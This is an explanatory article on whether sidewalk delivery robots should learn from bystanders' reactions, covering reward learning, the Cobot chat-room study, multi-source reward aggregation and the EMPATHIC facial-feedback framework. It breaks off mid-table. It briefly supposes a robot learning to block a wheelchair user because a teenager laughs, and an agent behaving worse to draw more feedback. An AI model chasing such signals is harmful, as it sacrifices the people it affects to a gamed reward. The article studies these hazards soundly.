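# Whose reactions should a robot in public learn from?

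## What it means for a robot to learn from the people around it

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food or groceries to a customer, mostly without a human driver. Suppose one stops on a narrow pavement in front of a wheelchair user, who cannot get down the kerb to go round it. A teenager laughs, and a shopkeeper whose door the robot half blocks scowls through the glass. The customer is waiting indoors and sees none of this.

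Scenes like this can now happen in many cities. In *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), Starship Technologies, one of the largest robot delivery companies, reported having more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. Its American competitor Serve Robotics had over 2,000 at the end of 2025. The laugh and the scowl both carry some information about how well the robot is doing, and in principle a robot with cameras and suitable software could learn from them. It is harder to decide whether it should, and from whom, because the people on the pavement want different things and none of them agreed to teach it.

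### Learning from reward

Computer scientists model a learning agent as something that moves through a series of states. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, what stands in front of it, how far it still has to go. In each state the agent takes an action, such as rolling forward or backing up, which leads to a new state. A reward function gives each outcome a number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the rewards add up to more over time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, write the agent's goal in the standard way, as making the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

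r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A robot's behaviour depends heavily on what its reward function leaves out. In an invented example, the function gives 10 for a completed delivery and nothing for anything else, with γ at 0.9. A delivery three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. Backing up to let the wheelchair user through adds two steps and lowers the value to about 5.9, so the robot pushes on. If a programmer adds an immediate penalty of 5 for getting in a wheelchair's way, pushing on is worth only about 2.3, so the robot backs up. The wheelchair user affects the robot's behaviour only through that penalty, which somebody had to think of in advance.

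With human feedback, a robot's designers don't have to think of everything in advance. Knox (later one of the EMPATHIC researchers) and colleagues modelled a framework called TAMER on clicker training for animals. A person watches the agent and clicks a button to judge what it does. The agent learns from the clicks, without access to a programmed reward.

Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives on purpose to tell the robot how it did, such as a button click or a spoken correction. Ambient feedback is behavior that people near a robot produce anyway, such as expressions, gestures, remarks and changes of path, when the robot uses it as a learning signal. Cui and colleagues call this "implicit human feedback" and point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and rebuke automatic doors. They expect it to carry less information per minute than explicit feedback and to be harder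 to interpret. Its advantage is that people provide it without any extra effort. The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on what people know, though, since a shopkeeper who finds out that the robot learns from scowls may well start scowling at it on purpose.

Learning from people also differs from responding to them. When a pedestrian steps aside, a robot can treat the step as part of the current state and go ahead because the way is clear, or treat it as a reward signal and become less likely to repeat what made the person move. Any competent pavement robot does the first without changing its policy. Much of the field research on robots in public recorded people's reactions to robots that did not learn from those reactions, including some that a hidden person controlled remotely. Such studies can establish which signals people give off, but not that a robot would behave better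 if it learned from them.

### The people on the pavement

The operator is the company or institution that deploys the robot and is responsible for it. The customer is the person using the service, such as someone who ordered a delivery. A bystander is someone near the robot who did not set out to use it.

Researchers also call bystanders "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) used the term in *The Forgotten in HRI*, a call for papers for a workshop on human-robot interaction (HRI). She and her three co-organisers argued that the field had worked mostly in laboratories and should also study people who end up near a robot without seeking it out.

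The large majority of people who encounter a delivery robot are not its customers. Serve co-founder Burk Chun told Fortune (2025) that more people will walk next to the company's robots than will ever get a delivery from one, and that people, unlike robots, have a right to the sidewalk. For *What we Learn on the Streets*, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024) interviewed three Starship staff members, who avoided the word "user" and called everyone other than customers "people". One of them guessed that the company knew anything about only one percent of interactions, the formal ones, and said that most of the work "affects people without relationships to us and without feedback to us".

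Three interviews at one company are limited evidence, and the one percent is as much a figure of speech as a measurement. But the proportions probably wouldn't be very different for any robot that crosses a town to reach one door.

The word "bystander" covers people in different positions. The teenager and the wheelchair user are both bystanders, but only the wheelchair user is stuck. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss similarly think the research vocabulary obscures differences by sorting everyone into users and people who are merely co-present.

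A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the robot acts and whose preferences it is meant to serve. People are customers or bystanders because of how they came to be in the scene, but they are principals only if someone has decided that the robot is there to serve them. The operator of a commercial robot is nearly always a principal, since it pays for the machine and sets its goals, and the customer usually is too. Whether a bystander can be a principal is disputed.

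### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a useful way to divide up that dispute. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked at proposals for an AI that acts on society's combined ethical views and argued that every such design involves three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He wrote about ethical views more than everyday interests, and had much larger systems in mind than delivery robots, including superintelligent ones, but the division applies easily enough to robots on the pavement.

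Baum's own example of standing is a self-driving car. Driving fast suits the occupants, while driving slowly saves energy and so benefits nearly everyone else. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. A car that learns how to drive only from its occupants denies standing to everybody outside it, even if nobody at the manufacturer thought of the choice that way. A delivery robot that learned only from customers' ratings would likewise deny standing to the wheelchair user.

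In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who designs technology for a city should treat non-users as stakeholders. Starship is more selective, according to staff interviewed by Dobrosovestnova and Weiss. The company gives special thought to elderly people, because a fall could be serious, and consults wheelchair users in most places where it operates. One interviewee said that disabled people had been "much more vocal as a group". Dobrosovestnova and Weiss inferred that human couriers, whom the robots also affect, may get less consideration because they have less of a collective voice.

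On the pavement, measurement means working out from a person's reaction what they think, what they are reacting to and whether they mean it. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also react late or in anticipation, and there is usually more going on around them than the robot, so a teenager who laughs as it passes may be laughing at a phone.

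The method used to aggregate people's reactions can change the decision even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose the robot could squeeze past the wheelchair, and that this action has the following made-up scores. The customer gets +1 because the food arrives sooner, the shopkeeper +1 because the doorway clears, and the teenager +1 because it's funny. The wheelchair user gets −5. The action wins a majority vote by three to one. Adding up the scores gives −2, which rules it out, and so does judging the action only by its effect on whoever fares worst. If the wheelchair user has no standing, meaning their score isn't counted, the action passes under all three rules.

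Baum argues that even a very capable robot cannot work all this out from nothing. A learning process may revise who counts, but it does so by a procedure that somebody chose at the start, much as American women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Designers therefore still have to make ethical choices, even if they ask society what it wants. That seems right, and it applies with more force to a robot that learns from whoever is in front of its cameras, because the choice of camera angle can determine whose reactions count.

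### Evidence about the world and preferences to be served

Some reactions are useful because they are evidence about the world. A gasp means that something just went wrong, whoever gasps. Other reactions express a preference that the robot might serve, such as wanting it to go faster. The same reaction can do both, as when the wheelchair user grimaces. But reactions do only one often enough for the distinction to matter, and a stranger may provide good evidence without being entitled to have the robot do what they want.

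*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in Sydney in which strangers could act as witnesses for a robot. The team built a mock delivery robot and staged situations in which it got stuck in front of something ambiguous, such as a puddle full of leaves that reflected the light. A pair of lenses then flipped open on the robot. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the robot's view, with the ambiguous object coloured in and a request for help, and could answer aloud. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controlled the seemingly autonomous robot, which learned nothing from the answers. Most people walked past in the first days, so the team added a waving flagpole and later a beep to attract attention. A passer-by who says "that's a puddle" gives the robot a fact without telling it where to go or how fast.

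The customer indoors is in the opposite position, with a clear interest in the delivery and no idea what is happening outside.

A robot needs to combine people's reactions differently depending on whether it uses them as evidence or as preferences. With evidence, it makes sense to weight each source by its reliability and to trust ten witnesses who agree over one who doesn't. Reliability doesn't matter for preferences, because the wheelchair user isn't mistaken about wanting to get past just because she is outnumbered. A robot that treated her grimace as one noisy reading among several would let the other reactions outweigh it. The opposite mistake is just as bad. If the robot took the teenager's laugh for a preference and tried to get more laughs, it would learn to block wheelchairs.

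Baum draws a closely related distinction between reasons for consulting many people. One is procedural: people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is the "wise crowd", the hope that many views together produce better results than one. He observes that the second reason requires a standard of "better" that did not come from the crowd. Similarly, a robot can use a gasp as evidence of failure only if it already has a goal, and that goal came from a principal. More recently, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik separated moral aggregation, which includes combining uncertain descriptions of the facts, from social aggregation, which combines different people's values. They think work on alignment often does social aggregation only implicitly.

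### What operators say about learning from the public

Several operators describe robots that improve with experience, but none of the descriptions below includes a robot that changes its policy because of how passers-by reacted.

Coco Robotics comes closest in its wording. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, by its chief AI scientist (Zhou, 2025), lists "Continuous Learning from Human Feedback" as one of three research pillars, beside pretraining on video from the fleet and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from reward) in simulated streets. The feedback comes from remote teleoperators, who work on Coco's side and step in when a robot meets a situation it cannot handle. Coco is developing algorithms that turn each intervention into a training signal.

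Starship Technologies describes a "continuous learning loop", fed by over 125,000 road crossings a day, that improves perception, navigation and safety. According to the company's *Privacy Policy* (2025), its robots record no audio, and it tries to avoid filming identifiable people through measures such as recording at low resolution and using some fixed cameras that film only from the knee down. Such footage might show a person making a detour, but the robots would have trouble reading facial expressions from it. The company lists mapping, software testing, incident analysis and safety improvement as its uses for uploaded recordings. DoorDash told The Robot Report that it trains its robot Dot by reinforcement learning and by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded demonstrations.

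Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, explains that the company's models identify pedestrians and project the paths of moving things around the robot. The company expects the models to improve with data on the unusual cases its fleet meets each day. Pedestrians are therefore part of the state that the models take in, but their reactions influence the robot's design through employees. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) recounts how the company noticed that pedestrians judge where a robot is heading by watching its wheels pivot. The robot's steering system makes that cue easy to see.

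Starship's staff described the same process to Dobrosovestnova and Weiss. When something keeps happening on the street, they estimate how often it occurs and how much it matters, and compare that with the cost of a change. People kept breaking the robots' flags, so the company planned a cheaper flag. Staff were surprised that passers-by were willing to free stuck robots, and the company later had the robots ask for help. In one case, the public learned from the robots. Drivers used to stop at crossings to let a robot go first, until they discovered that it would wait anyway.

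Conversation may make such exchanges more common. In April 2026 Serve Robotics (2026) announced Maggie, a prototype that talks with people in real time, and Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026) described a promotional video in which Maggie asks a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing. Maggie can answer a remark, but neither account describes it learning from one. Members of the public can email explicit feedback to Serve Robotics, which says that its staff review the available logs, video and accounts from the people involved whenever someone raises an issue.

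The companies' silence is only weak evidence that their robots don't learn from people's reactions, because they have commercial reasons to keep training methods to themselves. Some also reserve broad rights over what their robots record. Serve Robotics, whose robots capture both video and audio, includes training AI models and "human movement modeling" among the purposes in its *Privacy Policy*. Language that broad could cover learning from reactions even if no one has tried it. Some operator may already do this privately, but there is no public evidence of it.

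## Cobot: a software agent rewarded by 254 people in a chat room

In 2000, computer scientists, most of them at AT&T Labs, let the users of an online chat room train a program called Cobot by rewarding and punishing it. Cobot had no body or camera, but it is relevant to robots in public because its designers had to combine feedback from many people who wanted different things, and they counted how much feedback each person gave.

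The chat room was part of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users moved between the rooms of an imaginary mansion, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act on each other. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others, answering questions about who talked to whom and making crude conversation. On 10 May 2000 its developers enabled it to act unprompted and to learn which actions people liked. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports on the five months that followed.

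Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people it had never seen interact, or remark on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"). In four of the actions, Cobot started a topic by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. The other two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce a "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot based its roll calls on a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation.

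Any user could give Cobot explicit feedback by typing "reward" or "punish" at it, which gave it a positive or negative number to learn from. The team also counted some verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them smaller numbers. Isbell and colleagues call these signals implicit, and they come close to ambient feedback, since people had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them. They were much easier to interpret than a smile on a pavement because the server recorded who typed the verb and at whom, so nobody could mistake a hug aimed at Cobot for a reaction to something else in the room.

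It was less clear which action a hug was for. Cobot credited all feedback to whichever of the nine actions it had taken last, but it also kept answering questions and chatting, and some users probably rewarded it for a good answer. The team treated these cases as noise.

### A separate value function for each user

Cobot's designers kept a separate value function for each user, rather than feeding everyone's rewards into one for the whole community. A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from now on if it takes a given action in a given state.

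When somebody typed "reward", only that person's value function changed. The state was also specific to each user, and included how active they were, how many of their usual companions were in the room, and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Cobot used each user's value function and state to derive a policy for that user, which gave each of the nine actions a probability. When it was time to act, Cobot mixed the policies of everyone in the room and drew an action at random from the mixture.

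Suppose the mixture is a plain average, which is the simplest version but not necessarily the one Cobot used. The learned policy for one user, whom the researchers call User M, chose roll calls with probability 0.99. When Cobot has not learned a user's preferences, all nine actions are equally likely, so the two kinds of roll call have a combined probability of 2/9, or 0.22. The average is 0.48 when M is in the room with two such users and 0.30 when M is there with nine. It drops to 0.22 once M leaves.

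Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because people have different tastes, which meant Cobot had to take account of who was there. They could have added each user's presence to the description of a single shared state, but then Cobot would have had to learn that identity mattered more than, say, how fast people were typing.

Speed was another reason. Cobot received feedback on fewer than 700 actions a month, and the team expected people to stop teaching if they saw no effect. If a shared state records whether each user is present, every added user doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten users make 1,024 combinations, and Cobot had about 250 users.

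The team also expected a few users to provide far more training than everyone else, and did not want those users' tastes to dominate. With a separate policy for each user, extra feedback from one person makes Cobot's estimate of that person's preferences more certain but doesn't overwrite what Cobot has learned about anyone else.

### Why the designers did not add up the rewards

Isbell and colleagues refer readers to a paper by their co-author Christian Shelton for the details of how Cobot learned and combined policies. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, he argues that rewards from different people are not comparable. A user of a shared television who gives rewards twice as large as another user's shouldn't get twice the control over what is on, but does if the system adds the rewards up. If one person gives +1 for sports and another gives +1 for politics,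 the two are tied, and the second can win every time by giving +2 instead.

Cobot's records contain an example of the problem, because users could reward the same action repeatedly and the numbers were added together. User M's feedback totaled 607.63 in absolute value over 594 actions, or about 1.02 per action. Another devoted trainer, User S, gave 105.93 over 69 actions, or about 1.54 per action. User S may have felt more strongly about each action, or may just have repeated the command more often.

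Shelton's second objection would hold even if everyone used the same scale. He simulated an agent in a small maze with two loops that meet in the middle. One source rewards the agent whenever it goes through a one-way door on the left loop, and the other rewards it for going through a door on the right. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards can do no better than to circle one loop forever, which satisfies one source and ignores the other.

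Averaging what each source would ideally want also works badly in this maze. In the corridor between the doors, one source always wants the agent to go left and the other always wants it to go right. Under the average, the agent is equally likely to go either way at each step, so it spends most of its time moving back and forth near the middle.

Shelton's solution is to give each source a limited budget of influence to spread over the possible situations. The probability of taking action *a* in situation *x* is

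π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

Here vₛ(x, a) is the share of source s's vote in situation x that goes to action a, and αₛ(x) is the share of its budget that s gives to that situation. Each source's α values add up to 1 over all situations, so giving more to one situation leaves less for the others. The sums include only the sources that are present.

The algorithm first estimates what each source prefers from the rewards it has given. It then casts votes on each source's behalf and adjusts them until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no source could do better by changing only its own votes. (The theory of assistance games deals with whether people could still gain by misreporting what they want.) In the maze, the algorithm uses most of each source's vote budget at the middle junction. The agent picks a direction there at random and then goes quickly round the loop in that direction.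 If one source leaves, the algorithm recalculates the votes from the stored preferences and serves the remaining source without new training.

Shelton tested this with two or three simulated sources, not with people. But his argument against adding up rewards doesn't depend on the test, and it also counts against adding the made-up scores for the robot that could squeeze past a wheelchair. Those scores could be added only because they were all on one scale, and a robot that reads faces has no such scale.

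Giving everyone an equal say stops the loudest user from taking over, but it also limits a person with much more at stake than everybody else. That hardly mattered in the Living Room, where the worst Cobot could do was bore or annoy people. But a wheelchair user who gets the same budget as an amused teenager is worse off than she would be under a sum that counted her −5.

### Who did the teaching

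Between 10 May and 10 October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own accord, and 3,171 of them drew a reward or punishment from somebody. The feedback came from 254 users, very unequally:

| Actions a user gave feedback on | Number of users |
| --- | --- |
| 20 or fewer | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

User M alone gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of all the actions that received any. If Cobot had learned a single value function for all users, M's love of roll calls would have counted about as much as the opinions of dozens of ordinary users combined.

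The separate policies worked as intended for people who taught Cobot a lot. The policies learned for M and User S closely matched the rewards each had given. User S's policy chose comments about the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. When either of them came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards what they liked, and it returned to a more even mix when they left. This limited M's influence, but other people in the room still got more roll calls whenever M was there.

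Some preferences depended on the situation. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its "home" room, trained it in private, and seemed to want different things from it there than in the Living Room.

For the vast majority of the 254, though, Cobot learned a policy close to chance. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most people gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and may not have had one. In the mixture, their near-random policies diluted M's influence without steering Cobot toward any particular action. The design kept M's feedback from swamping that of less active users, but Cobot still could not learn what those users wanted.

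### Falling rewards and the meaning of silence

Cobot's average reward went down, although a rising average is the usual sign that a learning agent is succeeding. People also gave less feedback overall, counting both rewards and punishments, so they were not simply switching from praise to blame.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tastes drifted. LambdaMOO's users loved novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. The second is that people whose tastes stayed the same stopped responding once Cobot did what they wanted. They cite Users M and S, who both gave less feedback over the months even though Cobot had learned their preferences well.

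Two users are not many, and they may have got tired of typing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, raise fatigue as a rival explanation for the same pattern in other studies. Their experiment separates the two explanations a little better. Online participants taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two of three rounds, some participants saw a bad dog, some a mediocre one and some a good one. In the last round, everyone saw the dog take the same mediocre route. People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that round an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

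People therefore judged the step partly by comparing it with what the dog usually did. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent would do there. As the agent learns to choose a good action every time, V(s) rises to Q(s, a) and the advantage falls to zero. On this model, a satisfied teacher should stop giving feedback. The experiment makes it more plausible, though it doesn't prove, that M and S stopped for that reason.

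A learning agent that ignores this can unlearn what people taught it. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a situation to demonstrate this on a small wheeled robot running TAMER, the clicker-training framework. They trained it to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed put. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate of how good staying was. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of the robot's current policy, so any reward strengthens the behaviour and giving no feedback leaves it unchanged.

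Trying to get more feedback from people who have gone quiet can also backfire. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback decreased. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent did worse at its task.

Silence can itself be evidence. Cui and colleagues note that some researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean what a person implies by withholding explicit feedback. What silence implies depends on the person. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual agent in 227 sessions. In 125 sessions the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after mistakes, in 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 the trainer mostly punished mistakes and stayed silent after correct actions,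 and in 3 the trainer rarely responded to either.

Suppose a trainer of the first type never misjudges an action, and says nothing after 10% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. If correct actions and mistakes were equally likely beforehand, an action met with silence is nine times as likely to be a mistake as to be correct. For a trainer with the opposite habit, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was correct.

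In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) found it more useful to read silence as approval. Their 26 volunteers judged moves in Pac-Man and gave no response about 30% of the time. A learning program did better when it treated those silences as "good", even when the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would mean "bad". But the recorded moves were already better than random ones, so assuming every move was good also beat assuming every move was bad. Cederborg and colleagues, who included Cobot's lead designer, acknowledge that this partly explains the result.

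No one reacted to about 95% of Cobot's actions, though some of those were decisions to say nothing, which gave people little to react to. Some of the silence probably came from people who were satisfied or indifferent, but unhappy people could go quiet too. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a fuller account, explains that LambdaMOO users could "gag" any object, after which they no longer saw its text. Someone who gagged Cobot had nothing left to punish, so their silence would have looked the same as M's contentment, even though Cobot had annoyed them so much that they shut it out.

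This problem would be worse for a pavement robot. If people complain less after a month, they may have got used to the robot or started crossing the road to avoid it. The robot would need separate evidence to tell which, such as a count of who still uses that side of the street.

### What LambdaMOO had that a street lacks

Cobot could keep a value function for each user because every user had a persistent name, which let it connect today's punishment with last month's. The name could be a pseudonym, and most people kept their offline identities private. A robot on a pavement sees strangers, and to build up a record for each of them it would have to recognise their faces or bodies, which is much more intrusive than remembering a chosen nickname.

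The users also came back repeatedly, and many had known each other for years. Those who gave Cobot the most feedback had months to show what they liked. Even so, Cobot learned almost nothing about most of the 254 users. A passer-by who meets a delivery robot once, for a few seconds, would give it far less to learn from.

The users knew, at least roughly, that they could teach Cobot. They had two commands for doing so, although their understanding of what the commands did varied a lot. They could also use one command to tell Cobot to leave a user out of its social statistics, and another to stop it from speaking aloud for a while. A group of regulars could tell it to ignore a particular person. Before the experiment began, the lead designer had spent several months in LambdaMOO making friends, learning its etiquette and floating the idea. Some people still complained that Cobot made the Living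 Room noisier. Isbell and colleagues describe the controls on Cobot as apparently the minimum necessary, in a place whose users were unusually fond of clever programs.

Counting only the people present also suits a chat room better than a pavement. Nobody outside the Living Room had to read Cobot's roll calls, so it made sense that absent users had no say, but on a pavement the same rule would leave out the customer indoors. Drawing actions at random from a mixture works best when people meet the agent often, because someone who gets an unwelcome roll call now may get a topic they like in ten minutes. The wheelchair user may meet the robot only once, so a one-in-three chance that it backs up is not much use to her.

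Limiting how much any one person can teach would be easier to carry over to a robot. Within a single encounter, the robot only has to tell people apart while they are in view to count ten scowls from one shopkeeper as one person's opinion. Across a whole day, it would need to recognize that the shopkeeper it sees at noon is the one who scowled at nine.

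## EMPATHIC: learning a task from the faces of people watching

Cobot's designers decided in advance how much reward a hug was worth. Nobody has a reliable list of such values for facial expressions, so Cui and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch, tried to learn them from data. In the first stage of their EMPATHIC framework, researchers record people watching an agent whose rewards the researchers know, and train a model, called a reaction mapping, to estimate those rewards from the people's faces. In the second stage, an agent that receives no other reward learns from the model's estimates.

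### A reward function that the agent cannot see

In the standard model of a learning agent, a programmer writes the reward function. Cui and colleagues define a different problem, in which the reward function belongs to a person, H, and the agent never sees it. Eight ingredients make up the problem:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

Five of them are standard: the states S, the actions A, the probabilities T that an action leads from one state to another, the probabilities d₀ of starting in each state, and the discount factor γ. The other three describe the person. Rᴴ is the hidden reward function. Xᴴ contains everything the agent might observe of the person's reactions, such as video of their face. Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given Rᴴ and what the agent has done so far. The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards under Rᴴ.

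The agent therefore has to infer the reward function from people's reactions. A shopkeeper who wants a clear doorway is likely to scowl when a robot blocks it, so the scowl is evidence that the shopkeeper's reward function assigns a low reward to blocked doorways. How strong the evidence is depends on Ξ, which the agent doesn't know either. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays the same over time but that reactions can change as a person gets used to the agent, much as Cobot's most devoted trainers came to give less feedback.

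This definition also determines whose reactions count, though perhaps unintentionally. The agent succeeds if it does well under Rᴴ, where H is whoever produced the reactions. A robot that learned to block wheelchairs because it amused a teenager would therefore be solving the problem correctly. Cui and colleagues write mainly about agents that adapt to their end users, who have a fair claim to be served. But the definition doesn't distinguish these users from strangers, and it has no rule for when two people disagree.

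### Recording people with money at stake

To train a reaction mapping, the researchers needed many recordings of faces, each labelled with the right reward. Because they couldn't observe anyone's Rᴴ directly, they chose a reward function R and paid people according to it, so that people would want what R rewards.

The task was a simple computer game called Robotaxi. A yellow bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid and gets +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. Each of 17 participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and won or lost a dollar for every point the taxi scored. They first practised driving it themselves. They also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance but might have made them care more about how it did.

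The taxi was programmed to drive badly. After each pickup or crash, it chose at random whether to head next for a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car, and at every step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. Participants sat in an isolated room and knew that the team was recording their reactions "for research purposes", but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or to be expressive. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort rubbish in seven short episodes. They earned $2 for each can the arm put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for each wrong item.

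Earlier researchers had usually told people to teach with their faces, which makes the feedback at least partly explicit. The largest such study was *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, in which 561 people trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. A model could predict their feedback from their faces more accurately when the researchers had told them to use facial expressions. The study showed that an agent could learn from those predictions alone, but only in a simulation. Cui and colleagues believed their system was the first to try to learn from people who had no instructions to teach or react.

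### How well people could read the faces

Before building a model, the six researchers tested whether they could do the model's task themselves. Each watched one episode from every participant, with the participant's face and the game shown side by side. Coloured masks hid which objects were passengers, roadblocks and cars, and the researcher had to rank the three from best to worst by watching the face.

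The team scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. The researchers' mean was 0.209, equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order when guessing would get 50%. Only one of the six, with a mean of 0.569, did significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests. Another scored −0.176. The faces evidently contained some information, but most observers would get little of it, since these researchers had designed the experiment and were concentrating on one face at a time.

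Two of the researchers also marked every smile, pout, nod, head shake, eye-roll, frown and raised eyebrow in the recordings. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but were not linked to either, even though everyone had money at stake in the taxi's performance. Several earlier systems had treated any smile as praise. No single gesture seemed to distinguish a −1 from a −5. That would be a serious weakness on a pavement, where a robot needs to know whether it has mildly annoyed someone or trapped them.

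### From a face to a belief about the task

The reaction mapping starts with OpenFace, an existing program that measures facial muscle movements and head position in each frame of video. A neural network uses a series of these measurements to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. The best version used only frames from the event onwards, so its estimates came with a fixed delay. The network gets no information about the taxi or the map, so the same mapping can be tried on a different task.

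One estimate is unreliable, so the agent combines many. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and the agent keeps a probability for each. It updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is one of the six assignments, x is the recorded reaction and q is the reward event. Suppose all six assignments start out equally likely. The taxi hits a parked car, and the mapping, applied to the watcher's face, gives probabilities of 0.5 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for +6 (invented numbers). The two assignments in which a parked car is worth −5 now have a combined probability of 0.5, up from a third. A second crash with the same reading raises that to 0.66. The live agent then drives as if the most likely assignment were true.

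Cui and colleagues tested the mapping in three ways:

| Test | Watchers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the three objects from recordings kept out of training | The 17 paid participants | Better than chance (p = 0.0024) |
| Learn to drive the taxi from live reactions | 10 new, unpaid people | 9 of 10 sessions beat a random policy |
| Rank eight recorded movements of the sorting arm | 14 of the paid participants | τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034) |

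The first test used new recordings of people whose other sessions the model had trained on. The model generally did badly on participants whom the researchers had also found hard to read. That suggests some people's faces reveal less, in which case a robot that learned from faces would learn mostly from expressive people.

The live test is the closest to a robot learning on the spot. In seven of the ten sessions, the agent came to favour assignments that put passengers first, which led to the best driving. Two of the six assignments do this, so an agent guessing at random would favour one of them about a third of the time, and would do so in seven or more of ten sessions only about 2% of the time. But the agent became confident in only three sessions, and each session was a single episode of a game in which almost everything that matters is a sudden, visible event.

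For the sorting test, EMPATHIC averaged the model's output over each movement and then across everyone who had watched it. The three highest-scoring movements all involved a can, and the two lowest-scoring ones involved boxes. Averaging across people made sense here because they all had the same financial interest, so each face added evidence about the same thing. If half the participants had earned money when the arm failed, the same average would have hidden the signal.

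The team also tried to predict subtler quantities from faces, including an action's advantage over what the agent would usually do. Those models never did better than always guessing the average. The researchers suspect this is because faces look nearly identical from one moment to the next while the labels differ. The successful mapping recognised pickups and crashes, but a delivery robot spends most of its day doing other things.

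### What the payment does

The first-stage labels come from the taxi's score, not from participants' reports of how they felt. The mapping therefore learns what people look like when they gain or lose money. If a participant had enjoyed the crashes, the training data would have paired a grin with −5. The payment makes this unlikely because it makes the person's Rᴴ match the known R, at least during the session.

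Nobody pays passers-by on a street when a delivery goes well. A robot could still use the mapping to guess whether a stranger is pleased, but to judge the delivery from that guess, it has to assume that the stranger wants the delivery to succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that assumption. A watcher who shares the robot's goal smiles with probability 0.7 after a good action and 0.3 after a bad one. A watcher who finds failure funny does the reverse. Let p be the probability that this particular watcher shares the goal. Then

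P(smile | good) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

P(smile | bad) = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

The two add up to 1, so if good and bad actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action was good, given a smile, is simply 0.3 + 0.4p:

| Probability that the watcher shares the goal | Belief that the action was good, after a smile |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 |
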